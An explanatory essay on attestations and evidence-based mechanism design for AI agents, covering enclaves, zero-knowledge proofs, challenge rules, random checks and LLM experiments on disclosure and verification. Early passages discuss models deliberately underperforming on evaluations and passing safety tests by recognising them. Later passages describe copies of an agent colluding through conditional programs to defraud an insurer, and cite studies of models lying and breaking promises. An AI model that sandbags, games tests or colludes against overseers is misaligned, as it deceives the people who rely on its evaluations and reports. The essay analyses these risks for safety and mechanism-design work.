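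Even a perfectly attested score proves only how the model answered the test questions. A high score on a secret test of an ability is strong evidence that the model has that ability, because it could hardly have answered correctly otherwise. But a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because it may have underperformed intentionally. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that do this in evaluations.

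A model can likewise pass a safety test by recognising it and behaving well while it lasts. Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe. Unsafe models pass if they recognise the test, which happens 80% of the time, and fail otherwise. Safe models always pass. Of every 100 models, 98 pass, including 8 unsafe ones, so passing lowers the probability that a model is unsafe only from 10% to about 8.2%. An attestation proves that the model passed, but the supplier still cannot tell whether it passed because it is safe or because it recognised the test.

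A failure is much more informative, because a single attested reply in which the agent reveals one supplier's prices to another refutes the claim that the model never does this. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could show such replies to a regulator as proof that an audit fell short. This works best if every reply carries an attestation, because a provider that can choose when to attach one will leave it off replies that show failures.

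### What forging an attestation costs

| Attestation | Event it proves if it is genuine | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The theorem follows from its assumptions | An error in the checker |
| Signed credential | Someone with the key signed it | The private key, or a weakness in the signature scheme |
| Enclave attestation | A model with this hash produced this reply | A flaw in the hardware or firmware, or the vendor's key |
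| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give this reply | A flaw in the software or the underlying mathematics |
| Attested test score | The model got this score on this test | A way to forge the enclave attestation or proof behind it |

In Ben-Porath and Lipman's model of forgery, an agent pays δ for each fake. With attestations, most of the cost often comes before the first fake, from stealing a key or breaking a chip. Once the agent has a stolen key, δ is close to zero, so the planner has to compare the cost of the theft with everything the agent could gain before someone discovers it and cancels the key.

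Some designs make keys harder to steal by never giving them to the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks the agent's permission and carries out the operation itself. The agent therefore cannot leak or copy the keys, though a thief could still attack the intermediary.

Enclaves have a history of security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack published in 2021, 2024 and 2025. When someone discloses a flaw, users can stop accepting attestations from the affected versions. A provider could also run the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so that a verifier can choose which vendor to trust or insist on all of them. But this would put the weights at greater risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

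A zero-knowledge proof avoids these hardware risks, but its software can still contain errors. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers have used Lean to prove that the protocol is secure but have only tested the programs that carry it out.

The mathematics behind an attestation can also turn out to be weaker than people believed. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new and valid discovery but declined to name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Both governments said there was no immediate, widespread threat.

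Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027.

As long as the algorithms remain secret, outsiders cannot tell which attestations are at risk. NanoZK is not secure against quantum computers, because it relies on the difficulty of calculating discrete logarithms, which such computers could do quickly. Sable and FlashProve rely mainly on hash functions instead.

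The joint statement adds that the weaknesses "have always existed". If they make it possible to forge signatures, some signatures never proved as much as people thought. A planner who relied on them made the same mistake as one who trusts receipts that any debtor can forge. Old records would also become less reliable, since a forger could backdate a new signature. A public log limits this problem if people can verify that it contained a record before anyone could have forged the signature.

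### Other copies, future behaviour and intentions

All these attestations concern particular statements, computations or tests. Even if the agent proves that model A wrote the order, the company could be running another copy of model A that passes the supplier's prices to a competitor. Anyone who has the weights can easily copy them, and the supplier cannot examine a computation it doesn't know about. A single-use credential can prevent two copies from spending the same money, but it cannot show that only one copy is running.

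The agent can prove part of what the supplier wants to know about its future behaviour. If it attaches a new proof to every reply, the supplier can check each time that the weights have not changed. But the same weights can behave differently when the company gives the agent new instructions. Song's system therefore also commits the provider to any hidden instructions, although it does not guarantee that information from outside tools is true. It is also impossible to test the model on every possible input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens.

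To put the difference between models and intentions in the notation of evidence sets, suppose the agent runs model A or model B, and intends either to keep the prices secret or to leak them. Let E_A be the event that model A wrote the order, and E_B the event that model B did. If the agent can prove which model it used, then

> M_agent(A, keep) = M_agent(A, leak) = {S, E_A},
>
> M_agent(B, keep) = M_agent(B, leak) = {S, E_B}.

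A planner can therefore treat the two models differently. But if nobody else has evidence about the agent's intentions, and preferences do not depend on those intentions, measurability requires the same outcome whether the agent intends to keep the prices secret or leak them.

The agent's promise of secrecy does not change these sets, because a model that intends to leak the prices can make the same promise. A zero-knowledge proof would show that model A wrote the promise, but not that model A will keep it. If lying made model A even slightly worse off, its promise could count as evidence under Kartik and Tercieux's result about honesty. The supplier would need more than model A's word to believe this, since any model can say that it dislikes lying.

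## Using attestations in agreements between AI agents

A supplier that can check which model wrote an order still needs rules for what follows from the result. The first proposals concerned the companies that build AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) examined how developers could let outsiders check claims about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems. It treated verifiable claims as only part of trustworthy development, which also depends on laws and their enforcement.

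Later proposals concern the agents themselves. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call for shared systems outside the agents, which would complement their training as traffic lights complement driving lessons. These systems include:

- certificates that state, for example, which tools an agent can use or how it handles sensitive information;
- IDs that link an agent to its certificates, and sometimes to a person or company that answers for it;
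- commitment devices, such as money held in escrow or *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically.

If agents refuse to deal with others that lack a certificate, developers have a reason to earn one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists commitment and trust problems among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents. Its suggested remedies include privacy-preserving monitoring and letting agents inspect or simulate one another.

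The infrastructure proposal shares an idea with implementation theory but barely uses its results. Chan and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman on full implementation, but only for assurance contracts, in which pledges take effect once enough people have made them. They do not cite Lipman's later work with Ben-Porath on evidence.

### Deals inside trusted hardware

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, but a buyer who has heard the description can use the idea without paying. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that AI agents negotiate inside an enclave, which can forget what it has heard:

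1. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
2. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything.

Suppose the invention is worth 1 million dollars with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could earn 400,000 dollars from it without the buyer. Without the enclave, the inventor doesn't disclose the invention and earns 400,000, and the buyer gets nothing. With the enclave, they split the additional 600,000 equally, so the inventor gets 700,000 and the buyer 300,000.

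Stephenson and colleagues state that full disclosure at this price is the unique equilibrium outcome once both sides have opted in. Much of the uniqueness that makes this resemble full implementation comes from the assumptions. A bargaining formula fixes the split, so the agents cannot settle on a different one. The parties can also refuse to opt in. If each expects the other to refuse, neither gains by opting in alone, so no deal is also a Nash equilibrium. A small reward for opting in would remove this equilibrium. The paper cites contract and bargaining theory but no implementation theory.

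The arrangement can still work if the agents make mistakes. A buyer's agent that overpays can lose no more than its budget, and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. Imperfect hardware is harder to deal with. Stephenson and colleagues consider splitting the secret among five hardware providers so that any three could reconstruct it. They guess that a conspiracy among three providers would be discovered about 4.4% of the time and would then cost each of them $7.5 billion. On these rough assumptions, the scheme protects secrets worth up to about $1 billion.

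The inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the invention has certain properties, but the buyer may not know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, pays for a product after seeing proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds, and then discovers that it is an elephant.

### Programs that disclose information conditionally

Agents could also use programs that examine each other before deciding what to reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the idea with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 thinks that country 2's army is probably weak, so it offers country 2 little. If the army is strong, country 2 rejects the offer and they fight. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point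 that country 1 could attack. Country 2 may prefer to keep them out, so unravelling fails even though country 2 could prove everything.

Now suppose each country delegates its decisions to a program that can read the other's program. Country 2's program can be written to reveal everything only if country 1's program will accept an agreed division of the territory and not attack. Country 1 learns nothing if it submits any other program. An earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), stresses that ordinary disclosure cannot always achieve this.

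DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible in equilibrium. An outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives each player at least as much as he could secure while the others punished him and hid their information. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

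In the simplest construction, each program cooperates only with the exact programs on an agreed list. A more flexible program simulates the others and cooperates if they would cooperate with it. To prevent an endless chain of simulations, the program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε at each level, and a shared random signal makes all copies do this together. A player who submits a different program can then gain at most

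> u × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, this is about 2% of u.

The theorem makes good outcomes possible, but worse ones remain possible too. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while an agent that exploits a cooperative partner gets 4 and leaves the partner with 0. Programs that read each other can sustain 3 for each agent. They can also sustain 1 for each, because an agent gains nothing by offering to cooperate with a program that always refuses, or a deal that gives one agent 1 and the other 3⅔.

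This is partial implementation, because conditional disclosure adds good equilibria without removing the bad ones. A planner could break a bad agreement by rewarding whoever exposes it, but these games have no planner. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that developers would have to coordinate on which outcome their programs aim for. Their paper draws on theories of disclosure and commitment games but does not cite the work on implementation with evidence.

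*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds a similar gap in a setting where one party has hard evidence and nobody commits to rules. Under its assumptions, the party with evidence would gain nothing from commitment, but in some equilibria she does worse than if she had no evidence to disclose.

Conditional disclosure also requires each agent to prove that the program it shared is the one that controls its behavior. Attestations are a natural way to do this. Sharing the code could expose private information in it, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something it should not. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

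### Paying for the right model

An invented example shows what the theorems on full implementation could add. A seller's agent writes reports for a buyer's agent. The contract should pay 10 dollars if the seller used a large model and 4 dollars if it used a small one. The seller can prove which model it used, at a cost of 1 dollar, and the buyer has no evidence:

> M_seller(large) = {S, {large}} and M_seller(small) = {S, {small}},
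>
> M_buyer(large) = M_buyer(small) = {S}.

The seller's evidence differs between the two states, so f is measurable. Under the obvious rule, the buyer pays 10 dollars for a report with a proof that the large model wrote it, and 4 dollars for any other report. This works, but the seller has to make a proof for every report from the large model. If a proof cost more than 6 dollars, the seller would not make one, and the buyer would underpay for good reports.

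Challenge rules avoid the routine cost. Suppose for now that the buyer also knows which model the seller used.

1. The seller claims to have used the large model or the small one.
2. The buyer pays the price for that claim, and either accepts the claim or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the seller pays 8 and may prove its claim. If it does, the buyer also pays 8. If it does not, the seller pays 2 more and the buyer receives 8.

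The table gives each side's total in dollars, including the cost of any proof but not the cost of running the model.

| Model used | Seller's claim | Seller, buyer if the buyer accepts | Seller, buyer if the buyer challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | "large" | 10, −10 | 1, −18 |
| Large | "small" | 4, −4 | −6, 4 |
| Small | "small" | 4, −4 | −5, −12 |
| Small | "large" | 10, −10 | 0, −2 |

A seller that told the truth proves it when challenged, because the proof costs 1 dollar and saves 2. The buyer therefore challenges only false claims. A seller that used the small model gets 4 dollars by admitting it and 0 by lying, so it tells the truth. Over 1,000 reports from the large model, proofs would cost 1,000 dollars under the obvious rule and nothing under the challenge rules.

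The seller must still be able to make a proof after a challenge. An enclave has to sign its attestation when the model runs, but a provider can produce a zero-knowledge proof later if it has kept the necessary data. The contract must also require the proof to cover the report already delivered. Otherwise, the seller could wait for a challenge before running the large model. Even this may not be enough for very short answers, because if both models would answer "yes", the seller can use the small one and still prove that the large one gives the same answer.

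### When the buyer cannot tell

A real buyer may not know which model wrote the report. Suppose it knows only that the seller uses the small model for 40% of jobs. If the seller always says "large", a buyer who challenges gains 8 dollars 40% of the time and loses 8 dollars 60% of the time, an average loss of 1.60 dollars. The buyer therefore never challenges, and the seller collects 10 dollars for every report. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because a buyer who expected honesty would not challenge either, and the seller could then gain by lying.

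Random checks work better here. The contract could require proof for a share a of all reports that the seller attributes to the large model, choosing them at random after delivery and refunding the cost of the proof. If the seller cannot produce a proof, it receives only 4 dollars and pays a fine G. Lying is unprofitable if

> 10(1 − a) + a(4 − G) < 4, or G > 6(1 − a) / a.

Checking 10% of reports requires a fine of more than 54 dollars and lowers the average cost of proofs to 10 cents per report from the large model. Checking 1% requires a fine of more than 594 dollars.

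Random checks work without an informed challenger because an honest seller gains by showing its proof. They would not have worked on the construction firm, because it wanted to hide its study.

### Agents that cannot pay

Fines deter only agents that can pay them. A seller's agent might be a new account with no money, which its owner can abandon after a successful lie. Under the challenge rules, a platform could hold the buyer's payment of 10 dollars until the challenge period ends. This is exactly what the seller would owe for falsely claiming to have used the large model. The buyer would have to deposit another 8 dollars to cover a failed challenge.

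Random checks require a larger deposit. With checks on 10% of reports, a newcomer with a single order must deposit more than 54 dollars to earn 10 dollars. An established seller with 1,000 orders can use one deposit for all of them, because it faces only about 100 checks. The rule therefore favors large sellers even if newcomers are just as honest.

Linking agents to people or companies makes fines easier to collect. But the challenge rules also depend on everyone wanting to avoid losing money. A rival posing as a buyer could spend 8 dollars on a false challenge to make an honest seller lose 9 dollars, including the cost of the proof.

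### Copies that cooperate against the rules

Nash equilibrium does not rule out joint deviations. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail. If the buyer's and seller's agents are copies of the same model, they may be unusually good at predicting each other and coordinating.

In the basic example, the agents have no joint reason to lie, because the buyer loses whatever the seller gains. Suppose an insurer refunds the buyer whenever the seller claims to have used the large model. If the seller used the small model and says so, it gets 4 and the buyer loses 4. If the seller lies and the buyer accepts, together they gain 10 at the insurer's expense.

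The challenge rules are supposed to prevent this. A buyer that challenges the lie gets 8 on top of its refund, so the agreement to lie is not a Nash equilibrium. But suppose the agents can use conditional programs of the kind DiGiovanni and Clifton describe. The seller's program lies and pays the buyer 3 dollars if the buyer's program will accept the lie, and tells the truth otherwise. The seller then gets 7 instead of 4, and the buyer gains 3 instead of losing 4. The buyer can no longer collect the reward for a challenge, because the seller's program tells the truth to any program that would challenge the lie.

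Commitment devices can therefore undermine the planner's rules as well as enforce them. Chan and colleagues warn more generally that better cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group. In this example, the insurer could protect itself by ordering its own random checks, because the seller cannot prove that the large model wrote a report if that model would not have written it.

### When good and bad agents have the same evidence

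Measurability keeps the supplier in the earlier example from separating agents that would leak its prices from agents that would not, unless their preferences differ. If they do, the supplier can sometimes offer a deal that only one kind of agent wants. Suppose the agent gains 5 dollars from trading with the supplier and could gain another 20 by leaking its prices. The supplier asks for a deposit of 100 dollars, which the agent loses if a leak comes to light. If this happens after 30% of leaks, the two plans are worth

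> keep the prices secret: 5,
>
> leak them: 5 + 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −5.

An agent determined to leak the secret refuses the deal, while one that only wants money accepts it and keeps the secret. Because their preferences differ, the deal separates the two agents, which the evidence could not do. But the supplier must be able to trace leaks reliably, because an honest agent would also refuse if it had more than a 5% chance of wrongly losing its deposit.

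A certificate helps only if bad agents cannot get the same one. Chan and colleagues describe how TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them. They cite a study that found websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

### Experiments with language models

The theorems assume that agents understand what evidence proves. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this assumption with a negotiation based on the enclave proposal. A language model acted as an inventor's agent and answered a buyer's question about an invention. The researchers used ten models, ten inventions and four descriptions of the environment, and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

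| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave, with no attestation | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passes | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation fails | 0.091 |

A bare statement that the environment was secure raised disclosure by 0.142, and a successful attestation added only 0.023 on average, though its effect varied widely between models. Seven models disclosed more after a successful attestation, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from 0.237 to 0.640. Three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.531. All ten disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare statement.

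The agents in this experiment were not in an enclave, and the attestation was just a tool's reply of "true" or "false". Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of trust, since a model may withhold information for other reasons. But the setup reflects a real difficulty. Bottazzi and Park point out that a language model gets information about its environment only from its input. Whoever controls that input could fake the tool's reply as easily as the statement, so both may be cheap talk to the model. The agent's owner may therefore need to check the attestation before sending the agent into the enclave.

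*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied how models make and check claims. In its game, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a job applicant or a used car, and tries to make the receiver overestimate some of them. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a limited number of checks, and each one reduces its payoff. The sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie. Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 rounds for each pairing.

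The researchers then had Grok 4.1 Fast send messages to GPT-5 mini under three sets of rules. The sender made up and exaggerated facts far more when the receiver could check nothing. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and instead left out unfavorable facts, as disclosure theory predicts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under these rules and least accurate when it could check nothing.

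Receivers also had trouble deciding how much to check. In the version with 12 facts, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini made equally accurate estimates, but GPT-4.1 mini spent almost four times as much on checks. Its average payoff was −0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5 mini. In the version with 24 facts, advice based on the best receivers' behavior improved Grok's frugality score by 18.7%. Models that check too much would benefit from rules under which agents seldom need proof.

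*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) reports that adding a verifier raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 80% in games where agents with different information worked together. This suggests that checking can catch mistakes, but it is little evidence of whether checking can catch deliberate lies.

Evidence on unverified promises is mixed. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest, while *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that cheap talk can make interactions between LLM agents more stable. Both findings can be true because cheap talk can be informative when the agents' interests are sufficiently aligned. Attestations matter most when interests are not aligned enough for this, as with a seller who earns 6 dollars more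 by naming the larger model.

### Privacy and power

Attestations can expose information that people have good reasons to protect. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to their users could endanger personal safety and discourage whistleblowing. Attackers could also use agents' IDs to find valuable targets. Voluntary disclosure does not fully solve this problem, because buyers may treat an agent that discloses nothing as if it had something to hide.

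To reduce the exposure of private information, a trusted intermediary could hold a user's identity and reveal it only in a dispute, and agents could use zero-knowledge proofs where possible. Challenge rules can reduce it further, since nobody discloses anything in equilibrium. But they work only if someone else already knows enough to challenge a lie, and that person's knowledge may itself be a privacy problem.

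Attestations can also shift power to those who issue and check them. Mahmud and colleagues note that stronger models and better verification tools could give large institutions a significant advantage over individuals. A dominant company could refuse to recognize its competitors' certificates, just as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp reviews to Google. Chan and colleagues say the European Union's Digital Markets Act has encouraged messaging services to work together, but that it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents.

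Even a flawed standard can be hard to replace once everyone uses it. The internet's main routing system lets any network claim, without proof, to offer a path to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out a false claim and took the site down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies such claims, partly because each gains little until many others have switched.
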